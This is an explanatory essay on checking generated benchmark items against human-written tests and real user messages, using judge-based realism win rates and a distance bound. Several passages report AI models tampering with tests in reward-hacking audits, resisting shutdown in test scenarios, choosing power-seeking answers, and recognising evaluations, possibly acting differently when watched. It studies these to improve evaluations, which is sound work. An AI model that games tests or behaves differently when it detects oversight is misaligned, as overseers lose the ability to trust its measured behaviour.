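The generated versions were mostly easier. The clear exception in the table is Llama 3.3, which fell from first place to last on CondaQA. In the published version, Gemini 2.5 Flash is a second exception on that test. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for deciding which of two models is better.

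The evidence on ranking is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The CondaQA percentages are consistent with 43 human-written and 44 generated bundles. On the human-written version, the four models behind Llama solved 16, 17, 17 and 18 bundles, so there was hardly any ranking among them to preserve. Llama solved 22 of the 43 human-written bundles and 16 of the 44 generated ones, a drop of 15 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 21. On questions about the unedited passages alone, Llama scored 81.0% on the human-written version and 81.4% on the generated one.

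The ranking didn't change on DROP. Five models can finish in 120 orders, so two unrelated tests would rank them identically only once in 120 times. The gaps were also fairly even, between 17 and 24 points. A developer choosing among these five models would have made the same choice with the generated DROP as with the human-written one.

The size of the DROP gap has a different problem, which is that the human questions in the comparison were unusually hard. Other researchers had earlier selected and edited them, and GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original test. It scored 84.8 on the generated questions, so these seem to be about as hard as ordinary DROP questions, and most of the gap may come from the choice of human questions. Gill and colleagues looked for an explanation and ruled out a software error. They also ruled out the human set's larger share of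 questions with numerical answers, because the generated set had even more of those.

The filters probably widened the gap on both tests. People disagree more about hard questions, so keeping only the generated questions on which two of three crowdworkers agreed likely removed some of the hardest. The human-written questions didn't go through this filter. A fairer comparison would collect new answers to both the generated and human-written questions and apply the same rule to each set.

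The tested models may have seen the human questions in training, since DROP dates from 2019 and CondaQA from 2022. That would make the human versions look easier than they are. The generated questions were mostly new. Of 50 that the researchers compared with the originals, nine DROP questions and no CondaQA questions were paraphrases of existing ones.

The study covers only two tests and one generator from 2024. Gill and colleagues say their step-by-step prompts may have made the items both valid and easy. They could have kept revising the prompts until the items were hard enough, but each round would have needed new validity checks and answers from people.

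### When the tested model wrote the items

A model may do unusually well on items it wrote. It tends to write items about topics it has information on, in wording it handles well. If it also writes the answer key, answers that repeat its mistakes are marked correct.

*Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, by Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues, includes an item that shows how a wrong key could distort scores. A model wrote a question asking for the largest number that pupils could add to 84 and still get a multiple of 4. There is no largest number, since any multiple of 4 will do. When asked to solve the item, the model answered 4. If that answer became the key, the model would get a point for its error, and a model that pointed out the flaw would be marked wrong.

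Gill and colleagues tested several model families because earlier work by Maheshwari and others had found inflated scores of this kind. A simple estimate of the bias is the writing model's score gap between the two versions minus the other models' average gap. For GPT-4 Turbo, this gives 6.0 − 1.3 = 4.7 points on CondaQA and 22.5 − 20.4 = 2.1 points on DROP. With so few items, neither figure is clearly different from zero.

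The bias could also extend to related models. DROP shows no sign of this, since the three OpenAI models gained 20.7 points on average from the switch to generated items, and Llama and Qwen gained 21.0. This supports the paper's view that bias doesn't explain why generated tests are easier. But on CondaQA, the OpenAI models each gained between 6 and 11 points, while Llama lost 15 and Qwen lost 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other exception, isn't an OpenAI model either. Chance could produce this pattern, but so could a bias toward the OpenAI family's own style, which would change the ranking.

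A developer can guard against this by having models from several companies write equal shares of the items, then reporting each tested model's score on each company's items separately. If every model does best on items written by its own family, the developer can leave those items out of that model's score.

### A field test with schoolchildren

Muszyński and colleagues compared generated items with human-written ones by testing them on people instead of models. The human-written items came from TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science in schools run by the education research association IEA. For an IEA project, they had GPT-4o write items in Polish for the fourth-grade TIMSS test and mixed them with the original items.

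Ten experienced teachers, five for each subject, first rated 80 generated and 20 original items per subject. GPT-4o wrote the generated items from prompts with zero, one, three or five example items, and the ranges below cover these four conditions.

| Teachers' ratings | Original maths | Generated maths | Original science | Generated science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and natural language | 84% | 83–88% | 80% | 78–85% |
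| Suitable difficulty | 91% | 72–84% | 82% | 62–68% |
| Ready to use | 66% | 46–63% | 58% | 39–51% |
| Attractiveness (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.63–3.89 | 3.77 | 3.00–3.15 |

The teachers rated the language of the generated items almost the same as that of the items written by people, but they found the generated items less suitable in other ways. A developer who had asked only about language would have missed those differences. The teachers agreed poorly about attractiveness and had no joint training session, so small differences on that scale mean little.

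The field test used 96 generated and 96 original items at schools in southern Poland in the autumn of 2024. After exclusions, there were results from 1,201 pupils. Each pupil answered a quarter of the items, so about 300 pupils saw each one.

The analysis relied on item response theory, which estimates the pupils' abilities and the properties of the items together. The chance that a pupil answers an item correctly is

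P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the pupil's ability, with 0 as the average. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a pupil has an even chance of answering correctly. If a = 1, an average pupil gets an item with b = 2 right about 12% of the time and one with b = −2 right about 88% of the time. The researchers flagged items with b above 2 as too hard and items with b below −2 as too easy.

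The item's discrimination, a, measures how sharply it separates weaker from stronger pupils. If an item has b = 0 and a = 1.5, two pupils with abilities of −1 and +1 have an 18% and an 82% chance of answering correctly. If a = 0.5, their chances are 38% and 62%, so the item gives little information about which pupil is stronger. A negative value means that stronger pupils do worse, which is often a sign of a wrong answer key or a misleading question.

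| Number of items with the problem | Original maths (47) | Generated maths (48) | Original science (48) | Generated science (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy or too hard | 2 | 14 | 3 | 18 |
| Low or negative discrimination | 3 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Answers don't follow the formula well | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Different for boys and girls | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A wrong option almost nobody chose | 14 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
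| At least one problem | 18 | 23 | 19 | 32 |

The main weakness of the generated items was their difficulty. Maths items were often too easy, especially multiple-choice ones, and science items that required a written answer were often too hard. Asking the model for more challenging items produced more that were very hard but also more that were very easy. Muszyński and colleagues say in their summary that generated and original items fitted the formula equally well, but for maths they counted seven generated items and two original ones that fitted poorly.

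The row on boys and girls concerns differential item functioning, which means that pupils of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. A higher score for boys on an item doesn't show this by itself, since boys might be better at the subject. Four science items showed such a difference, two generated and two written by people. Three of them were about electrical conductivity and favoured boys, and one was about staying healthy and favoured girls. The generated items were no worse in this respect.

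Some generated items were also too similar to each other. Item response theory assumes local independence, which means that among pupils of equal ability, success on one item shouldn't predict success on another. The only pairs that clearly violated this assumption consisted of generated items. In one pair, pupils had to find the area of a rectangle measuring 8 by 5 centimetres in both items. Two such items provide less information about a pupil's ability than two independent items would.

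Despite these faults, the original and generated items measured nearly the same ability. The estimated correlation between pupils' ability on the two was 0.88 in maths and 0.90 in science. This result rests on 1,201 pupils, so it is much firmer evidence about ranking than a comparison of five models. It may not hold for models, though, because they may respond to patterns in generated text that a ten-year-old would ignore.

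In the field test, generated items that teachers had rated favourably had problems about as often as those they hadn't selected. Of the 32 approved items, 18 had at least one problem, compared with 18 and 19 in the two other groups of 32. Three of the four items with negative discrimination came from the approved group. The teachers' choices did help with difficulty in science, where only 3 of 16 approved items were too easy or too hard, compared with 8 and 7 in the other groups. The groups came from different prompts, which may also have affected the results, but the comparison gives little reason to let expert ratings replace a trial.

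Muszyński and colleagues call their test a worst case for the model. Nobody edited the generated items beyond minor corrections, while specialists had refined the comparison items over years. The generator was also a 2024 model generating items in Polish.

### An older audit of safety questions

The 2022 dataset by Perez and colleagues contains human-written and model-written questions on the same 16 topics, such as desire for power. In October 2024, *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking* compared the two sets. An early Anthropic model wrote the generated questions, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how such a comparison can mislead.

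Claude 3 Haiku's answers differed by 23 percentage points on average between the human and the generated questions, and GPT-3.5's by 14. The largest gap was on power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human questions and 88% of the generated ones. But the auditors also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted in some of the data. If the power-seeking key was still inverted for one of the two sets of questions when they calculated these figures, the true gap would be 13 points, not 63. It is unclear from the post whether they had corrected the keys by then.

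Other defects could also have affected the answers. Some generated options contained hints such as "(CORRECT)", some items had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. The human-written questions always ended with "Answer:", while the generated ones never did. A difference in scores might therefore come from the formatting of the questions rather than their content.

The auditors also converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A simple classifier could separate human from generated power-seeking questions with 99% accuracy, although the auditors found it hard to tell them apart by reading. With newer generators, the classifier's accuracy fell to 70% and the gap in the models' answers shrank to 2 or 3 points, but only when the auditors told the generator which subjects the human questions covered. Much of the original difference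 was therefore probably in subject matter, even though both sets had the same topic label.

A language model graded the generated questions an average of 8.1 out of 10 and those written by people 7.2. These grades do not establish that the two sets measured the same thing.

### A comparison for items with hidden content

HearsayBench would suit this design because each of its 400 human-written messages has a record of who is speaking and what constrains them. A developer could give these records to a current model and have it write a second message for each. Both messages in a pair would have the same hidden content and scoring rubric, so differences in subject matter couldn't distort the comparison.

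Different informed readers should see the two messages in a pair, because anyone who has worked out one already knows the answer to the other. Suppose readers can work out the ban on girls' schooling from the human-written message about the twin brother but not from the generated one. If a model also fails only on the generated message, the text is probably the cause. The fairest way to compare difficulty is to use only the pairs in which readers worked out both messages, and to report how many pairs were excluded.

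Pairs also make the estimate more precise. If a model gets exactly one of the two messages right in 20% of pairs, about 300 pairs are enough to measure the average gap to within 5 points. With 43 pairs, the margin would be about 13 points. The developer should calculate the gap separately for each tested model, because an average over all of them could hide a change in the ranking. The tested models should include at least one from the generator's own family and several from others.

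## Comparing generated items with messages from real users

To find out whether generated items resemble what users type, a developer has to put them next to real messages and ask a judge which is which. The judge is usually a language model, because the texts are often long conversations and the number of pairs grows quickly. Comparing generated items with human-written tests does not show whether they resemble real messages.

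### Why the judge should see both texts

When a judge rates one text at a time, its rating depends on how readily it suspects a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate conversations from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The ratings clustered around a few values, and the model sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. A low rating from a judge that makes this error is weak evidence that a generated conversation is unrealistic.

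A forced choice between two texts avoids this problem, as it does with human raters, but the judge can use any difference between the texts. If the generated items are about medical emergencies and the real messages are about homework, the judge can get every pair right without considering the writing style.

### Choosing the real texts

Kissane and colleagues ran into this problem with their first set of real texts, 25 sessions from the first author's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Much less was at stake in these sessions than in a typical test scenario, so a judge could pick the more dramatic text as the test. They therefore made a second set of 30 conversations: ten from Claude Code, ten from WildChat involving misuse or harmful requests, and ten from WildChat with users in unusual or vulnerable situations.

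Length can also reveal which conversation is generated. When Kissane and colleagues asked a judge to find one generated conversation among many real ones, the judge's reasons included that the generated one was much longer. The difference has more to do with WildChat, where many conversations are short, than with the tests. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) sampled WildChat and found that about 67% of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. WildChat's data also dates from April 2023 to May 2024, and people use chatbots differently now.

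A real message should match the generated one in stakes as well as in length and subject. A student's question about an essay might be as short as the fisherman's question about his letter, but much less would depend on the answer.

A developer can also have a model write a neutral description of each real message, then have the generator write a new message from the description alone. The two messages have the same topic and roughly the same stakes, so the judge has to rely on the writing to tell them apart.

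Matching hides any difference in what the two sets are about. If a third of real messages are about timetables but few generated items are, matched pairs will never reveal it. The developer should also compare the mix of topics in random samples of each set.

### Calculating the realism win rate

The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the generated text as more realistic. A developer can calculate it as follows.

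1. Pair one generated conversation with each of the real ones.
2. Tell the judge that one conversation in each pair comes from a test and the other from a real user, and ask which is more realistic.
3. Show every pair in both orders.
4. Divide the number of times the judge picked the generated conversation by the number of comparisons.
5. Repeat this for the other generated conversations and average the results.

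The judge compares each generated conversation with 25 real ones in both orders, which makes 50 comparisons. If it picks the generated conversation in 10 of them, that conversation's win rate is 20%.

A win rate of 50% means that the judge can't tell generated text from real users' messages. A higher rate isn't better, because a judge that picks the generated text as the real one in 90% of pairs has found a difference but misinterpreted it. Reversing its answers would identify the generated text in those pairs.

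An average win rate of 50% against real conversations can be misleading. Half of the generated conversations might win every comparison and the other half lose every one, so the developer should also report the spread. A poor judge will also produce a rate near 50% for almost any set of items. To check for this, the developer can include a few deliberately clumsy items. If the judge doesn't spot those, its failure to spot the others isn't evidence that they are realistic.

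### Real materials in coding audits

Kissane and colleagues used the win rate to improve Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and observes how another model behaves in it. The auditor normally makes up everything the tested model sees, including its standing instructions, the descriptions of its software tools and the code it works on. The researchers gave the auditor a library of real examples of all three to copy or adapt.

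They tried this on five scenarios in which a user asks for a bug fix and forbids changes to the software tests, one of which is impossible to pass. The scenarios check whether the tested model tampers with the tests anyway, which is a form of reward hacking. They ran ten audits per scenario, with Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, tested model and judge. The average win rate against the Claude Code sessions was 4.6% with the standard auditor and 32.8% with the real materials. With the real materials, the judge also called the generated conversation too clean much less often.

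The library contained codebases that suited these scenarios, such as one with a real bug in the plotting software Matplotlib. The win rate was only slightly lower with less relevant codebases.

Making the audits more realistic did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests, but the experiment is too small to show that the unrealistic audits were accurate. With 50 audits per condition, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 20 percentage points. The judge still recognised the improved audits in two thirds of pairs, so the tested model may have recognised both versions. Kissane and colleagues call this part preliminary and point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real.

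The win rates have a similar weakness. Fifty audits and 25 sessions make 1,250 pairs, but the audits come from only five scenarios and the sessions from one person.

### Real conversations that look like tests

Real materials helped much less in a scenario where a coding agent learns that its operators are about to shut it down and replace it, and has a chance to prevent this. The win rate against the mixed set of 30 conversations stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%. The situation itself seemed to reveal that it was a test.

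To check this, Kissane and colleagues showed the judge pairs in which both conversations were real. Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick harmful conversations as the tests and coding sessions as real, and conversations with vulnerable users fell in between. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. The conversations a judge picks as realistic can therefore differ a good deal from the ones real users have.

The suspicion appeared far less often in ordinary replies. When Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 answered the opening messages of real harmful conversations, they mentioned being tested only about 1% of the time. Either they rarely suspect a test unless someone asks, or they rarely mention it.

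This matters for items with hidden content, because the people in them are often in trouble. A developer who keeps rewriting the message from the Tibetan man at the checkpoint to raise its win rate may end up removing the checkpoint. The item would then seem more realistic but no longer cover the users the developer was worried about.

The win rate of comparable real messages is a fairer target than 50%. If real messages from people in serious trouble win only 30% of their comparisons with a mixed set, a generated item of the same kind that wins 28% is about as convincing as a real one.

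### Better first messages but not better conversations

A chat has no codebase to borrow, so the user's messages have to be convincing by themselves. Showing the auditor examples of real messages didn't help much. A companion study instead used base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave these models many real WildChat messages, each with a short description, as examples or as training data. The models then wrote new messages from descriptions alone. On 100 descriptions the models had not seen, their messages were much harder to tell from real ones than messages written by Claude Haiku 4.5, an ordinary chat model.

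The researchers then let Petri's auditor use one of these generators in five scenarios that test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They ran ten audits per scenario and compared them with 25 WildChat conversations from vulnerable users. The win rate rose from 23% to 47%, close to parity, for the first message but did not improve for whole conversations.

The judge's explanations suggest why. They cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of cases without the generator and in 7% with it. Even with the generator, they often cited a harmful subject typical of tests, or a tidy narrative, which real people in a crisis rarely give.

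Only one of these two objections looks like a real flaw. When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it also often cited the harmful subject, but it rarely cited a tidy narrative. The narrative therefore seems to be a genuine difference between generated and real conversations, while the harmful subject sets off false alarms. (A model's explanation may not match what actually swayed it, so this is only suggestive.)

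The 47% is encouraging for a benchmark of single messages, but when a model plays the user over many turns, checking the opening message gives little evidence about the rest of the conversation. The sample is again small, with 50 audits from five scenarios.

### The order of the texts and the choice of judge

A critique later in 2026 tested the win rate itself. The critics generated ten conversations with Petri, five about an impending shutdown and five in which the tested model discovers a monitoring system. They paired each with ten technical conversations from WildChat and showed every pair three times in each order.

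Both judges favoured whichever conversation came second. Sonnet 4.5 picked the generated conversation 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it came second than when it came first. For Opus 4.5, a stronger model, the difference was 7 to 9 points. With an order effect of 36 points, generated conversations with a true win rate of 35% would win 17% of comparisons when shown first and 53% when shown second. A developer who always showed them second would wrongly conclude that they were indistinguishable from real ones.

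Showing each pair in both orders removes this bias from the average, but verdicts decided by order still pull the win rate towards 50%, because the generated text wins one of the two comparisons. A judge influenced by order therefore makes generated text look more realistic than a careful judge would.

The critics also had the same judges score each conversation separately from 0 to 10. No generated conversation scored higher on average than any real one, so these scores predicted a win rate of 0% for the generated conversations. When the judges compared conversations in pairs, the win rate was 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5, even after the order was balanced.

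Sonnet 4.5 separated the two kinds of conversation better when it saw them one at a time, which seems to contradict the case for showing texts in pairs. The single scores were useful here only because the critics could compare them with scores for real conversations. A tested model also sees one conversation at a time, so single scores may be closer to its situation. Ten conversations of each kind are too few to settle which method is better, and a developer can easily use both.

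The choice of judge matters at least as much. The critics also generated shutdown and monitoring conversations with the real-materials method. In a pilot of 50 comparisons, Opus 4.5 never picked the generated conversation, even when it appeared second. The 32.8% result came from bug-fixing scenarios, so the two results don't conflict directly. Still, that result depends on what Sonnet 4.5 can detect, and a more perceptive model might detect more.

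In part of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI reached parity between real and simulated sessions by keeping most of the real text. They took coding sessions of OpenAI employees, kept everything up to a certain point, and had a newer model continue while another model simulated the responses of the software tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 received the shared beginning and two endings, one real and one simulated, in random order. It picked the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time when the tool simulator also had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. All the user's messages were real, so no model had to imitate a user.

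### Measuring the differences directly

Counting particular features in generated and real texts helps a developer see what to fix, which a win rate doesn't do.

In *Why Synthetic Isn't Real Yet*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2025) compared generated telephone calls to contact centres with real ones. They generated the calls in four languages, using five methods, from summaries, topic outlines and quality reports of real calls. A model labelled the real and generated calls on 17 measures. Two trained annotators mostly agreed with its labels for a sample of the English calls.

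| Feature | Real calls | Generated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with interactional disfluency | 15–30% | 1–6% |
| Turns with positive sentiment | 5–6% | 15–25% |
| Agent's turns that show little initiative | 20–30% | 4–15% |
| Turns in formal language | 15–20% | 40–50% |
| Calls that move smoothly from point to point | 50–60% | up to about 90% |

The generated callers and agents were too cheerful, too formal and too well organised. The researchers explicitly asked for stumbles and transcription errors, but the instructions alone didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1-mini wrote most of the calls. Larger models did better on readability and sentence structure, but not on disfluency or the agent's behaviour. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

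Devanathan and colleagues count a feature as realistic if a statistical test finds no significant difference between real and generated calls, but a test with few data points can miss even a large difference. In English, one method passed on how customers' emotions developed, with a divergence of 0.206 between the real and generated distributions, where 0 means identical. Another failed on the types of questions people asked, with a divergence of only 0.003. The test had fewer data points for emotions because each of the 50 English calls counts only once, whereas every turn counts separately for question types. A developer should look at the size of the differences first.

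The differences also made generated transcripts less useful for tuning prompts. Devanathan and colleagues tuned prompts for a task in which a model answers questions about a call, such as whether the agent checked the customer's name. On real calls, prompts tuned on real transcripts scored 0.664 out of 1, and the best ones tuned on generated transcripts scored 0.598.

In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave models the first message and the chatbot's reply from real WildChat conversations, had them write the user's next message, and compared it with what the user had written. The main experiment in their 2024 preprint used 2,000 English conversations, nine models, 46 prompts and 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style.

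The simulated messages correlated only weakly with the real ones, partly because nobody can predict exactly what a stranger will type next. Ivey and colleagues gave the same task to 12 people, who matched the real users better than the simulations did on grammar but not on the other kinds of measure.

The models did clearly worse at predicting when a conversation would end. Many real users leave after the first reply, but the models carried on in 87.1% to 98.6% of cases. All nine models predicted the end of a conversation worse than chance, while people did better than chance. A benchmark whose simulated user always asks another question will contain longer conversations than real ones and will miss the users who give up.

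The models also matched real messages most closely when the user wrote politely, at length and with few typing errors. Ivey and colleagues conclude that models simulate only a narrow range of human dialogue. If so, a generated test mostly represents users who write like a language model.

### Why natural text can still look like a test to a model

People who rate naturalness judge whether someone would write a text like this, but a model may flag a text as a likely test for other reasons. AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, uses naturally worded problems written by people. Yet when Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of a model solving AIME problems came from an evaluation, it answered yes 99.9% of the time.

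Across all six groups of tests in that study, GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as evaluations. It also classed 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. When the researchers kept real conversations and regenerated only the last reply, GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% as evaluations, almost the same as for the untouched conversations.

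These figures show that a model can recognise a test from signs unrelated to fluency or plausibility, and many people already struggle to spot generated text. Most of these tests weren't made to pass as real messages, though, so a carefully written item might be harder for a model to recognise.

Items with hidden content may be recognizable because every detail serves a purpose, whereas real messages contain many details that lead nowhere. In one item, a girl mentions a twin brother, who turns out to be the key. In another, a fisherman describes only the stripe on a letter. An informed reader can find such an item entirely natural, but a model trained on thousands of puzzles can detect that it is structured like one.

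Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking of it unprompted. In the same study, references to an alignment evaluation appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 26.8% of tests for scheming, 1.2% of tests for reward hacking, 0.018% of real conversations and none of the capability tests, including AIME.

A model may also notice a test without saying so. Fortune (2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially in strange scenarios. Anthropic found that the newer Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more often than earlier models. Sonnet 5's internal representations also appeared to mostly distinguish evaluations from real use, whether or not it mentioned being tested. Anthropic saw only modest effects on behaviour so far.

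A drop in how often models say they suspect a test is hard to interpret for the same reason. According to Forkast, the safety organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested, or might only show it less. OpenAI writes that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, and in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises reading the alignment results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

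In a test of hidden content, a model that treats an item as a puzzle could score too high or too low. It may search harder for an unstated meaning than it would with a real user, which raises its score. It may also refuse to take the person seriously, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with the man at the checkpoint, which lowers its score.

To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a developer can mix the items with real messages and ask the model, in a separate session, which ones come from a test. If it scores very differently on the items it recognises than on the other items, recognition may be affecting its behaviour. The difference could also arise because the items that look most like tests are harder or easier for other reasons.

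### Whether scores on generated items carry over to real users

Several studies from 2026 ran the same systems on generated and human input. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, using a chatbot that answers questions from students at a Warsaw faculty. The chatbot has to find the right page among the faculty's documents before it can answer. Kucia and Gawlik had Google's Gemini Notebook generate 1,851 questions from the documents. They also asked students for questions they had recently needed answered, and got 322 from 89 people.

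The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, and the students' questions averaged 6.8. A generated question might ask about the administrative conditions for registering for the next semester, whereas a student might write "Timetable?". Only 165 of the students' questions had an answer on a single fixed page. The next table shows how often three versions of the search system returned the right page in the first five results.

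| Search system | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, by meaning | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, by meaning | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, by meaning and keywords | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

Every version scored about 29 to 37 points lower on the students' questions than on the generated ones. Keyword search helped with long generated questions but not with short real ones, so a developer who relied on the generated questions would have chosen the slowest system for no benefit.

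Kucia and Gawlik's claim that the ranking inverts is too strong, because scores of 54.5% and 52.7% on 165 questions are only three questions apart. It is safer to conclude that the third system's clear lead disappears. The first and third systems also have identical results on all five accuracy measures for the students' questions, which is surprising and may be an error.

Students keep asking about the same few pages, so a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would also score 54.5% on their questions. It would score 23.3% on the generated questions. A generated test that spreads its questions evenly over the documents therefore can't show that the real system is no better than a fixed list on the students' questions.

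The students wrote their questions for a survey, so the questions aren't quite natural inputs and may have been shorter than what the same students would type to a chatbot.

Two other studies replaced simulated customers with people in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for the benchmark's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. The simulated customers were more polite than people and gave more information at once. 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

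Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this by telling GPT-5-mini how people differ from simulators. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the model's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and it predicted the agent's success less well.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people differed more on some groups of tasks than on average. They chose 18 τ-bench tasks, three for each level of success that the agent had reached with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%. Its average success rate with the simulator was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with people in the United States. But on the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only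 39.0% of people.

Part of the first difference is an artefact of sorting the tasks by only five runs each. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so the agent could probably solve some of the "impossible" tasks occasionally. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain by chance. The agent's average over all the retail tasks was about 68%, so chance alone would more likely have raised the result.

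The simulator's predictions were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded with 39.4% of the former and 50.6% of the latter. In both τ-bench studies, people played a customer from written instructions, so even these results come from a test rather than from real customer service.

The best evidence that generated tests can rank models correctly comes from Sheahan and Carroll. They had 15 models answer 10,000 real WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to count the responses with any sign of misalignment. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri's generated audits. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

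This agreement is remarkable for tests with so little in common, but the models differ in age and general quality, which makes agreement more likely. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be detecting ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals. They also had to infer some model names in the Petri results from release dates. Agreement about the order of the models also doesn't show how often a given model will misbehave.

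Developers with access to real conversations can replay them with a new model. Williams and colleagues did this to predict whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common with new GPT-5-series models. They compared the method with a set of deliberately difficult prompts on 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations gave the right direction in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts in 7. The difficult prompts also came from real users, so the result shows that real text can mislead when the selection is unrepresentative, but it doesn't show how generated items compare.

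Replaying conversations is harder for hidden content, because a real message has no answer key and only the user knows what it left unsaid. Soon after each message was written, a developer would have to ask a user who agreed to share it what they had expected the chatbot to understand. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before releasing a system. A set of that size, with the users' own explanations, would let a developer score models on generated items and real messages by the same rubric.

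## What a passed check says about naturally occurring inputs

Suppose a set of generated items has passed every check. Informed readers recovered nearly all the hidden content, and raters found the texts about as natural as real ones. A model scored 80% on the items. The developer still needs to know the average score the model would get on natural inputs if someone graded them by the same rule.

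The developer has a good estimate of G, the model's average score on everything the generator could produce, but wants N, its average score on natural inputs. How far G and N can differ depends on how much the two kinds of text overlap. Human checks of the items provide little information about that overlap, and a hundred graded real messages are more useful.

### A limit on the difference

The total variation distance, D, is the share of the generator's output that someone would have to replace to make it match what users write in content and proportions. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common.

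If D is 0.2, then 80% of the generator's output matches 80% of the natural inputs, text for text. The model gets the same average score on the matching parts, so only the other 20% can make a difference. If g is its average on the unmatched generated texts and n its average on the unmatched natural ones, then

G − N = D × (g − n).

When scores run from 0 to 1, g and n can't differ by more than 1, so G and N can't differ by more than D. With D = 0.2, a model that scores 80% on generated items would score at least 60% on natural inputs. On a scale from 1 to 5, like HearsayBench's, G and N can differ by at most four times D.

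The limit holds only if the same text always gets the same grade, but the right answer can depend on hidden content. Suppose the message about the twin brother turned up word for word in a real chat log, but the girl who typed it was at home with a long illness. The right answer would be different even though the text was identical. D therefore has to compare texts together with their hidden content. Two sets could contain the same texts and still have a D of 1, and no reader who saw only the texts could tell.

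### What a successful detector proves

Nobody can calculate D directly, because that would require the probability of every possible text. But if a judge can tell generated texts from real ones, D can't be too small.

Suppose a judge sees one text at a time and half of the texts are real. With probability 1 − D, the text comes from the part that the two distributions share. Such a text is equally likely to be real or generated, so even a perfect judge has to guess and will be wrong half the time. The judge's error rate is therefore at least (1 − D)/2. If a is the accuracy, this means

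D ≥ 2a − 1.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) derive the same limit from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics. They also show that an ideal detector, given the probability of each text under both distributions, would reach this limit.

When the judge sees a real and a generated text side by side, it is forced to guess if both come from the shared part. This happens with probability (1 − D)², so the error rate is at least (1 − D)²/2, and

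D ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − a)).

In a side-by-side test, the error rate 1 − a is the realism win rate. Kissane and colleagues measured win rates of 4.6% for standard coding audits and 32.8% for audits with real materials, which imply a D of at least 0.70 and 0.19 respectively. The formula for single texts would give 0.91 and 0.34, which are too high because a judge who sees two texts has two chances to spot a clue.

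Their judge read whole transcripts, so some of the distance could come from the tested model's replies rather than its inputs. This probably matters little, because when the researchers ran ten audits each of Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 on one scenario, switching models had no notable effect on the judge's performance.

The 0.19 is almost certainly far below the true distance D. All the audits came from five bug-fixing scenarios with an impossible test, and very few real coding sessions look like that. A judge who knew the scenarios could pick out nearly every audit, which would put D close to 1. The 32.8% reflects only what Sonnet 4.5 detected without that information.

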